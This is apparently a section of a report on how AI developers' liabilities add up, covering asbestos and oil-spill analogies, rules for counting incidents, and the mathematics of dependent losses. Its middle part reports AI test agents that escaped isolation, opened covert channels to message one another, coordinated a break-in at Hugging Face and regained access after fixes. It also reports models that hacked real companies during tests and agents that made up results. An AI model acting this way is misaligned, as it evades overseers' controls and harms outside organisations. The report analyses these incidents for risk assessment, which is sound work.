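Asbestos litigation is the best-known case in which claims of limited size ruined companies. *Asbestos Litigation* (Carroll, Hensler and colleagues, RAND Corporation, 2005) estimates that about 730,000 people in the United States had filed claims by the end of 2002, against at least 8,400 defendants. Defendants and their insurers had spent about $70 billion by then, and more than 70 companies had gone bankrupt by 2004. Some claimants were dying of cancer, but most had less serious conditions. Spending came to about $96,000 per claimant, close to the $100,000 moderate loss in the illustrative book, and less than half reached the claimants after legal costs.

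Johns-Manville, the largest American asbestos manufacturer, filed for bankruptcy in 1982. It faced about 16,500 suits and expected some 52,000 in all. At about $40,000 each, the suits would together cost roughly $2 billion, nearly twice the company's net worth.

Total asbestos liability became ruinous partly because the diseases take decades to appear. Manufacturers had sold asbestos for most of a century before the bulk of the claims arrived, so they could no longer prevent the harm or include its cost in their prices. In 1973, a federal appeals court held manufacturers liable for failing to warn insulation workers, and other courts followed, which exposed the companies to claims from a very large number of people at once. Evidence that some executives had known of the danger led juries to award punitive damages. As the main manufacturers went bankrupt, claimants turned to firms with a weaker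 connection to asbestos.

AI shares some of these features. The exposed population is even larger, and one ruling can affect every claim of a given kind, as the decisions on Section 230 may. The state complaints against OpenAI also allege that insiders warned of dangers the company failed to address. But most harms from chatbots appear within months, and a developer can change a model as soon as it learns of a problem, whereas nobody can remove asbestos fibres from a worker's lungs. It is also harder to prove that a chatbot caused the harm, because suicide and psychosis have many causes, while mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, is almost always due to asbestos.

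Copyright claims are closer to asbestos claims in this respect. The copying took place years before the settlement, and Anthropic couldn't undo it. The copied works can be listed individually, and authors can seek statutory damages without proving a financial loss.

A recent model shows how delay can hide an accumulating liability. Minier, Loisel and Mamode Khan (2026), in *An INAR(1) Risk Model with by-claims applied to the PFAS issue*, study PFAS, the long-lasting industrial chemicals often called forever pollutants. In their model, each polluter brings an initial claim and also follow-on claims for health care and cleaning up. If N is the number of new initial claims in year k, the number of follow-on claims is

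M_k = (survivors from M_{k−1}) + N_k,

where each of the previous year's follow-on claims survives with probability ρ. With an average of λ new claims a year and no follow-on claims at the start, the expected number in year k is

λ(1 − ρᵏ)/(1 − ρ).

If λ is 100 and ρ is 0.9, there would be 100 follow-on claims in the first year, 410 in the fifth and nearly 1,000 a year in the long run. A company that based its annual budget on first-year claims would cover only about a tenth of the long-run number. Minier and colleagues had no data to estimate ρ for PFAS and suggest only that it is probably at least 0.5. For most AI harms ρ could be much lower, although injuries that need years of care would raise it.

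BP's largest losses came from one accident, the April 2010 explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, which killed eleven workers and began an enormous oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. BP later put its total cost at about $65 billion, almost as much as all defendants and insurers had spent on asbestos litigation by the end of 2002. Five years before the spill, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery had killed fifteen people but cost the company only about $2 billion, so an estimate of BP's possible losses based on Texas City would have been too low by a factor of more than thirty.

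BP survived the Deepwater Horizon spill by selling assets, temporarily suspending its dividend and spreading payments over many years. The spill dominated BP's losses, but claims averaging under $100,000 ruined dozens of asbestos companies. An AI developer could face both kinds of loss. Lawsuits by users resemble asbestos claims, and an AI-assisted attack on infrastructure would be more like Deepwater Horizon. The two kinds can overlap, since the spill also led to hundreds of thousands of separate claims for damages.

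### Accumulative catastrophe

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that moderate harms can not only add up but also combine to cause an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or an irreversible loss of humanity's potential. On what she calls the decisive hypothesis, AI would instead cause such a catastrophe through an abrupt, large-scale event, such as the actions of a superintelligent system that escapes control. She attributes this view to the philosopher Toby Ord, who defines catastrophe as "a single decisive event".

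Atoosa Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis is that a series of smaller disruptions could gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. In her scenario, set in 2040, AI-generated propaganda has made public debate nearly impossible, hackers attack power grids through household devices, surveillance has eroded trust in government, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others worse, and society might collapse after a shock that it would once have absorbed.

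The collective risk model can't represent this process because it only adds losses together. In Kasirzadeh's account, an event's damage depends on what happened before it. The same cyberattack might cost $1 billion in a resilient society but start a general collapse in a fragile one, so no fixed severity distribution describes both cases.

One objection to her definition is that if collapse requires a triggering event, the harm still comes from one rare event with an enormous loss, so it belongs with the catastrophes. In the terms of step 4, this is correct. A record of losses would show many years of moderate losses, then a single event that accounts for nearly all of the total.

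But the trigger does not have to be rare. Suppose society can withstand any shock smaller than 100 units, a larger one comes on average once in 1,000 years, and the size of shocks follows a power law with an α of 1.5. If accumulated harms reduce what society can withstand to 10 units, a shock large enough to cause collapse comes about once in 32 years. Restoring society's resilience would then remove 97 percent of the annual risk of collapse, while preventing one shock would only delay collapse until the next shock of similar size. The objection therefore does not affect step 4, but it weakens step 5, since the best way to prevent the rare event may be to reduce the moderate harms that precede it.

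Some slow catastrophes might not need a trigger. Kasirzadeh compares accumulative risk to climate change, in which each emission is minor but the combined effect may be irreversible. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter (Grey and Segerie, 2025), also divides systemic risks from AI into decisive and accumulative ones. It lists enfeeblement, in which people come to depend on AI for thinking they once did themselves, among the accumulative risks. If that continued long enough, humanity could lose control of its future without any single event causing the loss. Such a decline falls outside Kasirzadeh's definition, but it would be the clearest case of a catastrophe by accumulation.

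No one knows how likely her scenario is. It is a thought experiment, and she leaves open where the critical thresholds lie. It is also hard to say how much of the risk to attribute to one developer, because the harms come from many companies, governments and criminals. A developer's own accounts would omit most of these harms, since hardly anyone could successfully sue a particular company for a general loss of trust in public institutions.

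## Shared causes and what counts as one incident

Premise 2 of the argument is that incidents are independent, so one loss doesn't change the probability of another. This is a reasonable assumption for house fires in distant towns but a poor one for an AI developer. All copies of a model have the same weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, so a fault in one copy is in all of them and can cause losses in thousands of places at once. Whether catastrophes dominate the developer's aggregate risk can then depend on whether those losses count as thousands of incidents or as one.

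### How incidents come to depend on one another

A common cause is a single fault or event that directly produces many losses. It may lie outside the model. In August 2025, Anthropic installed a faulty configuration on servers that run its Claude models, and the servers occasionally produced corrupted text. OpenAI (2026) reports that one incompatible configuration update on 25 July 2026 disrupted ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and the interface other companies use to access its models, first for 51 minutes and then for 34 more.

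Contagion occurs when one incident makes another more likely. Attackers can use a password stolen in one break-in to commit a second, and news of a successful fraud can attract imitators.

A shared environment raises the rate of all incidents, even if none of them causes another. For example, developers may train their models in similar ways or switch off the same safeguards during tests. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the research organisation METR has collected 44 cases of misbehaviour by large developers' agents, which are copies of a model that work through tasks on their own using software tools. Some agents did things their users did not want, while others escaped from tests or made up results. The spread of these cases across developers suggests shared conditions, but we can't tell from a list of incidents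 how often agents behave this way.

A common cause, contagion and an environment that raises the rate of incidents can each produce a cluster of claims in a loss record, but they call for different precautions. Repairing the shared fault addresses a common cause, and separating systems limits contagion. A developer that does both may still face a high rate of new incidents if the environment stays the same.

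Common causes matter more when many firms rely on a few model providers. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They conclude that this concentration is the clearest new problem for insurers, because one provider's failure can cause losses at many insured firms at once. They cite Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who similarly thinks insurers could absorb a very large loss at one client but can't readily price a provider's mistake that affects many.

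The reinsurer Gen Re illustrates the difference with an imaginary insurer of 10,000 businesses. In a normal year, about 200 businesses suffer a contained cyber incident costing $250,000 on average, for a total of $50 million. But 4,000 of the businesses use the same AI coding assistant. If someone tampered with the assistant's underlying model so that it put a hidden weakness into their software, and each business claimed its full policy limit of $2 million, the insurer would owe $8 billion, or 160 times its losses in a normal year. Gen Re gives this figure as a ceiling and attaches no probability to it, since no such event has happened.

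### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI ran it with some safeguards off to measure the models' maximum capabilities.

METR sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that tens of thousands of agents were launched. They were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared service that supplied software packages. Those agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

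Even if only 20,000 agents ran, those 700 were less than 4 percent of the total. Hundreds of agents attacked the same company over the same weekend. If each agent had misbehaved independently, with a small probability, the misconduct would have been scattered and aimed at different targets.

A common cause explains part of this. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and METR explains that some tasks were impossible because of unintended errors in the test. The unsolved tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a task that some model had solved. The agents also ran on only two models, and most of the attack came from one of them, an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent.

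These separate difficulties became a joint attack through contagion among the agents. One agent found 14 sets of Hugging Face login credentials on the internet and posted them for the others to use. Another acted as a coordinator, and METR found that 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work traceable to its assignments. Together, the agents reached milestones that METR thinks none could have reached alone.

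The environment also raised the rate of misconduct. OpenAI reviewed the research model's training and found that attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems had become more frequent, partly because training had rewarded them. In later experiments, the instructions and software OpenAI uses in its products could reduce agents' tendency to break into such systems by a factor of more than 100.

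CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the behaviour emerged more than two months before the attack. In late June, agents took control of the shared package service, and on 4 July they used it so heavily that it became unavailable. OpenAI took the service offline, removed the shared credentials from new work, blocked the weak points it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. A day later, agents found another way to exchange messages. OpenAI had closed one channel, but the models were still persistent and still working on impossible tasks with reduced safeguards.

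OpenAI attributes the incident to a rare and unexpected combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. The first two factors contributed to the third, because persistent agents that could not solve their tasks went looking for other resources, and many found the message board that way. Multiplying the three factors' separate probabilities would therefore have underestimated the chance of their occurring together.

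The known damage is far below the catastrophic scale. The agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, gained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines, downloaded four private code repositories, and obtained credentials and some internal data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, and OpenAI says its own customers' data was unaffected. Both companies had to rebuild compromised machines. METR estimates that its investigation alone used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits.

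It is less clear how many incidents this was, and an investigator could reasonably count one, a handful, about 700 or more than 17,000. Hugging Face's log of the attack contains more than 17,000 events. The agents also used an account at a second company, which OpenAI does not name, and broke into software that a customer was running on the cloud service Modal. OpenAI treats its agents' attacks on its own systems as separate from the chain that led to Hugging Face, but on 19 July, agents running on a different model used material the earlier agents had left behind to regain administrator access to the package service.

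The same mechanism could operate outside a laboratory. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), argues that replacing the package service with email and shared documents, and the test agents with people's personal agents, would provide the ingredients for a worm, a program that spreads from one system to the next. Such a worm would spread among a product's users without the developer having to launch all the agents together.

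### One testing company, several developers

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that across six of those runs, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Irregular, a company that runs security tests for AI developers, had provided the test environments. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they had access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

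Four of the six runs attacked the same organisation because its website address matched the name of a fictional company in the test. In another run, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in the hour or so it was available. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into the company's infrastructure. That run involved both a common cause, which gave the model internet access, and contagion, which spread the attack to a victim the model had not chosen.

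Six in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, but that rate would be a poor forecast for the next test because the chance of a break-in was presumably much higher in the faulty environments than elsewhere. Anthropic gives no separate figure for the faulty environments.

Meta disclosed a similar case on 5 August. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) distinguishes the configuration errors behind the Meta and Anthropic cases from the attack on Hugging Face, in which an agent used an unknown software flaw to reach the internet. Irregular had also run Meta's test, and ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of 'misconfigurations'* reports that Irregular told the BBC the fault was the "exact same" one. OpenAI also blamed an Irregular misconfiguration for another incident, which OpenAI reported on 4 August, according to ComplexDiscovery. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging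 Face Incident in Plain English* reports that OpenAI said this incident was separate from the attack on Hugging Face.

Google later confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, again during a test run by Irregular.

| Case | Who ran the test | How the model reached the internet |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, attack on Hugging Face | OpenAI | Agents exploited an unknown software flaw |
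| OpenAI, reported 4 August | Irregular | Misconfiguration |
| Anthropic, three organisations | Irregular | Misconfiguration |
| Meta, one company | Irregular | The same misconfiguration, according to Irregular |
| Google, three companies | Irregular | Not established |

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* argues that every disclosure after Anthropic's concerned the same underlying issue, which came from a single test scenario, and that these were "not materially separate incidents". Anthropic says its three incidents each involved a different scenario. The two companies may mean different things by "scenario", since one faulty setup could be used with several fictional stories. Irregular also has an interest in a low count. Its statement predates Google's confirmation, so it does not establish whether Google's case had the same cause.

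Public records can list the same breach more than once. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor of AI incidents with summaries written by AI. It has two entries from 6 August for what appears to be the same breach by Meta's model. The OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) treats changes to the other company's systems as harm to property, while *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) says that no damage occurred. A third entry, *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026), groups the cases at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and a fourth, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), covers Anthropic alone. Anyone estimating the frequency of incidents from these entries would count Meta's breach three times and Anthropic's three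 breaches twice.

The disclosure of one incident can also lead to the discovery of others. Anthropic looked for the intrusions only because of OpenAI's disclosure, and the two victims it managed to reach had not noticed them. Incidents dating back to April therefore became public close together over the summer, which could look like a sudden increase in their rate.

### Ten thousand claims or one catastrophe

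Suppose a defect in a developer's model costs 10,000 customers $1 million each, for a total of $10 billion. Counting incidents by cause makes this one catastrophe at ten times California's $1 billion threshold, while counting by claim makes it 10,000 moderate harms, each far below the threshold.

This choice can reverse the conclusion about whether catastrophes dominate aggregate risk. Adding a 1 in 10 annual chance of this defect to the illustrative book of losses with a 1 in 200 annual chance of a $100 billion catastrophe raises the expected loss to $2.5 billion a year. Ordinary moderate incidents contribute $1 billion, the defect $1 billion and the original catastrophe $0.5 billion. Catastrophes account for 20 percent of the expected loss if each claim from the defect counts separately, and 60 percent if the defect counts as one incident.

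The method of counting matters even more for the tail. The year's total would pass $5 billion in about one year in ten. Moderate harms alone would have been enough to pass it in 96 percent of those years if incidents are counted by claim, but in none of them if incidents are counted by cause. The method affects the variance less, because the original catastrophe supplies about 85 percent of it even when the defect's claims count as moderate.

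The developer would lose the same amount of money under either count, so the difference lies only in how the losses are grouped.

The single-large-loss principle applies only to independent losses, which is a reason to group claims by cause. Ten thousand claims from one defect are not independent, though losses from two unrelated defects might be. Once claims are grouped, an incident's severity depends on how many customers the fault reaches as well as how much each one loses. The wide use of a single model could then produce a heavy tail even if no customer could lose more than $1 million. The tail index of 0.74 for cyber events in the study by Henderson and colleagues describes this kind of tail, in the number of victims with a common source of loss. Grouping makes premise 2 more plausible, but it makes premise 1 depend on how concentrated the market is.

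Anthropic's copyright settlement also counts as one incident of $1.5 billion rather than 482,000 small ones, because a single case resolved nearly all of the liability. The grouping is imperfect because authors who opted out could still bring separate claims with different results.

Grouping can also go too far. Every loss a developer causes depends in some way on its decision to release a model. If that decision counts as the root cause, the developer has had only one incident, and the claim that one incident accounts for its losses is true but uninformative. A more practical rule is to group losses that one repair would have prevented. Running the tests at Irregular in a properly sealed environment would have prevented Anthropic's three break-ins and, if Irregular is right, Meta's as well. The attack on Hugging Face is harder to classify this way, because OpenAI's repairs in early July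 didn't prevent it.

### Three rules for counting

Laws and insurance contracts need a rule for what counts as one incident, and existing rules were written for different purposes. California's SB 53 sets its threshold for "a single incident" and, as Gomez and colleagues point out, has no provision for adding incidents together. A developer that wanted to stay below the threshold would have reason to count related harms as separate incidents.

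The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA, covers computer failures at banks, insurers and other financial firms. Its detailed rules require a firm to combine related incidents that have the same root cause. The firm then judges their seriousness on several measures, including whether they affect more than 10 percent of users or 100,000 clients, last more than 24 hours, or cost more than €100,000. DORA doesn't govern AI developers as such, but its method could be applied to them.

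Gen Re describes model wording for cyber insurance policies that defines a widespread event as one whose trigger affects at least a set number of external computer systems. The model text suggests five, but an insurer can change this. A separate limit then applies to all of a policyholder's losses from that event, however many incidents or claims there are. In Gen Re's example, a limit of $100,000 per policy would cut the insurer's largest possible payment for the faulty coding assistant from $8 billion to $400 million. In this case the insurer gains from a broad definition of one event, but the losses themselves would not shrink, so policyholders would have to bear the rest or recover it from someone else.

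The table applies each rule to three kinds of harm.

| Harm | SB 53: a single incident | DORA: same root cause | Cyber policy: five or more systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect in a model that 4,000 firms use | Unclear whether it is one incident or 4,000 | One incident at each financial firm | One widespread event |
| Stolen model that many criminals use | Later attacks probably count separately | Depends on whether the theft is the root cause | Each attack counts separately |
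| Slow psychological harm to users | No obvious single incident | Possible common cause, but no clear beginning or end | Does not apply |

The model defect is the easiest case. If 4,000 firms lose $2 million each and the losses qualify as property damage, the total is eight times SB 53's threshold if they count as one incident, but no loss reaches the threshold if each counts separately. DORA's method is clearer, but it requires each financial firm to combine incidents itself. If the same defect affected forty banks, each would report its own losses, and a regulator would have to connect the reports. The insurance clause would group the losses if the defect reached enough systems, and no one would have to establish the root cause in detail.

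A stolen model is harder to classify because the theft may do no immediate damage. Gomez and colleagues note that under SB 53, theft of a model's weights is a reportable safety incident only if it results in death, injury or property damage. The developer may know about the theft but not about the harm, which occurs on other people's computers. Once criminals have the model, it makes many kinds of attack easier. Counting all those attacks as part of the theft would reflect the developer's responsibility, but each attack also depends on a criminal's decision and a victim's defences. A bank would probably record the weakness in its own systems as the root cause, and might never learn which model the attacker had used. Under the insurance clause, an attack on three systems would not be a widespread event even if a thousand similar attacks took place that year.

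Slow harm to users fits none of the rules well. Suppose a chatbot's tendency to encourage delusions leads to 600 serious injuries in a year, spread evenly over the months and across unconnected conversations. If each conversation counts as a separate incident, none reaches SB 53's threshold of more than fifty people. Grouping the injuries by month also falls short, because each month has exactly fifty. Grouping them by root cause produces a single incident with 600 injuries, which is well over the threshold.

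Gomez and colleagues propose grouping incidents that share a technical flaw, a model capability or a context of use, with a different time window for each. When they tested this on psychological harm from chatbots, the combined cases qualified for an international response. But Gomez and colleagues report that the harm reached only level 3 on a five-level scale in any one category, below the level 4 their severity test requires. They conclude that such scales don't measure distress or emotional dependence properly, so better grouping would not be enough without a better measure of the harm.

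## Adding up dependent losses

A developer can group losses by cause only if it knows the cause. It records losses with an unrecognised common cause separately, so any estimate of the yearly total has to allow for their tendency to occur together. A slight tendency for thousands of losses to occur together can make the total ten times as variable without changing which losses cause the worst years, while a single shared defect can change that completely.

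### Correlation and the spread of the total

Correlation measures how closely two losses rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Suppose N losses each have a standard deviation of σ, and every pair has a correlation of ρ. The variance of the sum consists of N variances of σ² and N(N − 1) covariances of ρσ², so

Var(X₁ + … + X_N) = Nσ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ).

With 10,000 losses and a ρ of 0.01, the expression in brackets is about 101, and the standard deviation of the total is about ten times what it would be if the losses were independent. The average of these 10,000 losses varies about as much as the average of 99 independent ones. Adding more losses barely reduces this variation, because the variance of the average never falls below ρσ².

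Kousky and Cooke (2009), in *The Unholy Trinity*, a paper on insuring natural disasters, call such correlations "micro-correlations". They are negligible between any two risks but dangerous in a large sum. Someone looking at a single pair of losses would need about 40,000 observations to distinguish a correlation of 0.01 from zero with reasonable confidence. In groups, the correlation is much easier to see. Two separate groups of n losses have totals whose correlation is

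nρ/(1 + (n − 1)ρ),

which for a ρ of 0.01 is 0.50 when each group has 100 losses and 0.99 when each has 10,000. Cooke, Kousky and Joe (2010), in *Micro Correlations and Tail Dependence*, found this amplification in American flood insurance claims.

Correlation does not change the expected total, or therefore the catastrophe's share of it. In the illustrative book, changing the catastrophe's share of the variance would also take a great deal of correlation. Even if correlation made the moderate incidents' standard deviation ten times larger, it would be only $100 million, compared with $14 billion for a 1 in 50 catastrophe.

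### Copulas and tail dependence

Two losses can have almost no correlation and still be extreme together. Statisticians describe this with a copula, which is the joint distribution of the losses' percentiles. It shows, for example, how often both losses are in their worst 1 percent, regardless of how much money that involves. Kousky and Cooke define upper tail dependence as the probability that one loss exceeds a given percentile of its own distribution when the other exceeds the same percentile of its own, in the limit as that percentile approaches 100.

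The table compares two copulas. The first, a Gaussian copula, is the dependence between two normally distributed variables with a correlation of 0.5. In the second, the two losses are independent except in one year in 100, when both fall at the same percentile within their worst 1 percent.

| | Gaussian copula | Independent except in the worst 1 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the percentiles | 0.48 | 0.03 |
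| Chance that the second loss is above its 95th percentile if the first is | 24% | 23% |
| The same for the 99th percentile | 13% | 100% |
| The same for the 99.9th percentile | 5% | 100% |
| Tail dependence | 0 | 1 |

The Gaussian copula has sixteen times the correlation but no tail dependence. Normal variables have no tail dependence at any correlation strictly between −1 and 1. Kousky and Cooke point out that tail dependence is a property of the copula, so making either loss heavier-tailed doesn't change it.

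Kousky and Cooke find signs of tail dependence in insurance claims from Florida between 2002 and 2006. When they ranked the monthly claims in each county, the highest wind and flood claims tended to coincide. Wind and flood damage are often unrelated there, since a river can rise without a storm and a windy storm can bring little rain, but a severe hurricane causes both. Hurricane Katrina in 2005 also led to claims on types of insurance that earlier disasters had barely affected, including cover for cargo, floating casinos and workers' injuries. A developer's fraud claims and data-loss claims could likewise be unrelated in most years but rise together after the theft of a model.

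Tail dependence weakens the case for pooling. In one simulation in *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026), an insurer with tail-dependent losses gained nothing by doubling its policies from 100 to 200, because the multiplier it needed to apply to its prices did not fall. *Explicit Finite-Sum Tail Risk Measures for Hierarchical Market–Credit Copula Aggregation* (2026), a study of bank losses, compares copulas when a bank combines risks in several stages. Diversification still prevails for the most extreme totals with Gaussian copulas, but each stage may amplify those totals with a tail-dependent copula.

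Data from ordinary years may not reveal which copula applies. *Upper Comonotonicity and Risk Aggregation under Dependence Uncertainty* (De Vecchi, Nendel and Streicher, 2024) proves that even losses with arbitrarily small positive dependence can seem independent below some threshold and move together perfectly above it. The second copula in the table is of this kind. A follow-up, *Hidden Dependence and Aggregate Tail Risk* (De Vecchi, Nendel and Vanduffel, 2026), considers a lender that knows each borrower's probability of default and knows that the true dependence is close to a particular Gaussian copula. At a high enough confidence level, the lender could still need to plan for losing everything it has lent.

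That figure is a worst case, not an estimate. De Vecchi and his co-authors acknowledge that some readers will find such extreme dependence unrealistic, but argue that without enough data on extreme losses, an analyst should leave a wide range of possibilities open. For AI, a defect in a widely used model is one known way such dependence could arise.

### Losses that move together completely

Complete dependence is the simplest extreme case. If n power-law losses are always equal, their total is nX, and for high x

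P(nX > x) = P(X > x/n) ≈ n^α · P(X > x).

For independent losses, the single-large-loss principle gives n · P(X > x) instead. With ten losses and an α of 1.5, the multiplier on P(X > x) is about 32 if the losses are completely dependent and 10 if they are independent, so complete dependence makes a very large total about three times as likely. But no single loss dominates the total under complete dependence, because each contributes exactly a tenth.

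When α is below 1, independent losses have the larger multiplier instead. With an α of 0.5, the multiplier for ten losses is 10 if they are independent and about 3 if they move together. Ten independent losses give ten separate chances of an enormous loss, which is also why pooling is harmful for losses with an infinite mean.

Moderate harms can produce an enormous total even without heavy tails. Suppose a developer has a million customers, each with a 1 percent chance per year of losing $100,000. The expected number of losses per year is 10,000, as in the illustrative book. If the customers' losses are independent, the total is close to $1 billion every year. If they always coincide, the total is zero in 99 years out of 100 and $100 billion in the other. In that case, the developer's accounts would look just like those of one that faced only a 1 in 100 chance per year of a $100 billion catastrophe.

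### When the single-large-loss principle survives

Between independence and complete dependence, the single-large-loss principle sometimes holds. Foss and Richards (2008), in *On Sums of Conditionally Independent Subexponential Random Variables*, separate two ways in which it can fail. For two losses,

P(X₁ + X₂ > x) = P(X₁ > x) + P(X₂ > x) − P₂(x) + P₁(x),

where P₂ is the probability that both losses exceed x, and P₁ is the probability that neither does but their sum does. If P₁ is negligible compared with P(X₁ > x) as x grows, a very large total requires at least one very large loss. If P₂ is negligible too, it almost always involves only one.

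Foss and Richards study losses that depend on a shared random factor but are independent once its value is fixed. Broadly, the principle still holds if the shared factor can't make large losses too much more likely, except in circumstances that are rare compared with a single large loss.

In one of their examples, each loss is the sum of its own shock and a shock common to all the losses. Both shocks follow power laws, with tail index α for the individual shocks and β for the common one. The principle holds if α is less than β, which means the individual shocks have the heavier tail. If β is smaller, a large common shock makes all the losses large together, and the principle fails.

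Even when the principle holds in the limit, a common shock can be the main danger at realistic loss levels. Suppose 10,000 customers each have a minimum individual shock of $10,000 with an α of 1.5, and the common shock also has a minimum of $10,000, with a β of 3. The expected total loss is $450 million. If the total is near $1 billion, the common shock is nearly four times as likely to be the cause as one customer's own shock, because all 10,000 customers suffer it. The two causes are about equally likely at $2.3 billion, and a single customer's shock is the more likely cause only above that.

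Another example in the paper shows a subtler failure. Each loss has the Weibull tail P(X > x) = e^(−x^β), with the same β for all losses, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A very low β makes every loss more likely to be enormous, so one enormous loss is a sign that others may be enormous too. If one of two losses exceeds a very high level, the probability that the other does too approaches about 22 percent. (The paper prints this ratio upside down, which would make the probability greater than 1.) When the total of the two is very large, at least one loss is very large, and in about one case in eight both are.

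This second example is unlikely to describe AI incidents, because its tail is heavier than any power law, with 1.6 percent of losses exceeding a million times the unit of measurement. If β has a minimum above zero, the principle holds again. It also holds if the losses share an unknown power-law tail index that is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 2. So a developer that doesn't know its α can still rely on the principle in the limit, even if all its losses share the same α.

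Lognormal losses joined by a Gaussian copula also satisfy it. Søren Asmussen and Leonardo Rojas-Nandayapa proved this in a 2008 paper that *Tail Asymptotics of Random Sum and Maximum of Log-Normal Risks* (2014) cites. As long as no two losses are perfectly correlated, the probability of a very large total is the same in the limit as for independent losses with the same distributions.

The reason is that the logarithms of the losses are normal. If one loss is k times its median, the median for another loss with the same distribution becomes k^ρ times its usual value, where ρ is the correlation between the logarithms. If ρ is 0.5, a loss of 10,000 times the median typically comes with one of 100 times the median, which adds only 1 percent to the total. If ρ is 0.9, the second loss is typically about 4,000 times its median, or 40 percent of the first. That percentage falls towards zero as the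 first loss grows, but it is still 25 percent when the first loss is a million times its median. So for strongly correlated losses, the theorem may not be a useful guide at any total a developer could face.

Some versions of the principle apply to events that cause several losses at once. In *Multivariate Subexponentiality and Interplay of Insurance and Financial Risks*, Konstantinides and Passalidis (2025) model an insurer with several lines of business, where one event can produce claims on some or all of them. They show that, under certain conditions, an extreme total is almost always due to one such event, even if claims and the insurer's investment returns depend on each other. The damage doesn't have to fall mostly on one line of business. This version suits a developer whose worst event might lead to lawsuits, repair costs and lost data at the same time.

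### Incidents that trigger others

A standard model of contagion is the Hawkes process, in which each incident temporarily raises the rate of new ones. As *Ruin Probabilities for Risk Processes with Non-Stationary Arrivals and Subexponential Claims* (2013) sets it out, the rate at time t is

λ(t) = ν + Σ h(t − τ),

where ν is the rate of incidents that arise by themselves, and the sum runs over the times τ of all earlier incidents. The function h gives the extra rate that an incident causes as time passes. The total area under h, which we can call b, is the average number of further incidents that each one triggers directly. It must be below 1, or the incidents would multiply without limit.

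Each original incident leads on average to b others, which lead to b² more, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − b) including the original. If an incident costs μ on average, the long-run loss per year is νμ/(1 − b). The same formula appears in *Nonlinear Hawkes Processes* (2013). When b is 0.9, 1,000 original incidents a year lead to a total of 10,000. A developer that could cut b to 0.8, perhaps by cancelling stolen passwords faster, would halve its expected losses even if the number of original incidents stayed the same.

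Clustering of this kind raises the variance but rarely produces an enormous total. Over periods much longer than a cluster, the variance of the number of incidents is 1/(1 − b)² times that of a Poisson process with the same average. If the book's 10,000 moderate incidents came from a Hawkes process with a b of 0.9, the standard deviation of their total loss would rise from $10 million to $100 million, and the total would still practically never reach $10 billion. Even with a b of 0.99, it would reach $10 billion only about once in 3,000 years, far less often than the catastrophe occurs at either of the book's probabilities.

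*On the Hawkes Process with Different Exciting Functions* (2014) uses a more general version of this fact. Large departures from the average number of incidents are exponentially unlikely, so when claim sizes are subexponential, an extreme total is more likely to come from one very large claim than from an unusually high number of claims. *Exact asymptotics of ruin probabilities with linear Hawkes arrivals* (2023) compares the process with a simpler one in which all the claims in a cluster arrive at once, which corresponds mathematically to grouping claims by cause.

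Other models let a single event produce a batch of claims. In *Ruin theory incorporating MIPP-type jumps*, Hu and Sayit (2026) describe a catastrophe that leads to smaller claims, each of which may lead to more. With n levels and a rate of λ at each, the expected number of claims per period is λⁿ. If λ is 2, that is 8 claims with three levels and 1,024 with ten, while for a λ below 1 the number shrinks towards zero as levels are added. Both models may be a poor fit for slow harms. Minier and colleagues rejected the Hawkes process for PFAS pollution because its sudden bursts don't resemble contamination that takes years to spread and clean up.

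The conclusion about Hawkes processes also depends on each incident triggering only a modest number of others. If the number of victims of a single fault has a heavy tail, as Henderson and colleagues found for cyber events, the number of claims does too, a case the original five-line argument left out.

### A shared defect in the book of losses

Suppose that, in the illustrative book, a shared defect makes all moderate incidents 50 times as frequent as usual in one year in 25, on average. In those years the developer has about 500,000 moderate incidents instead of 10,000, and at $100,000 each they cost $50 billion. The defect and the $100 billion catastrophe occur independently.

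Moderate incidents now push annual losses above $10 billion in 4 percent of years, compared with 2 percent for the catastrophe. If the individual claims all count as moderate incidents, the catastrophe is no longer the main source of losses above $10 billion. The expected cost of moderate incidents also rises, from $1 billion to $2.96 billion a year, because the defect causes additional incidents as well as making them coincide.

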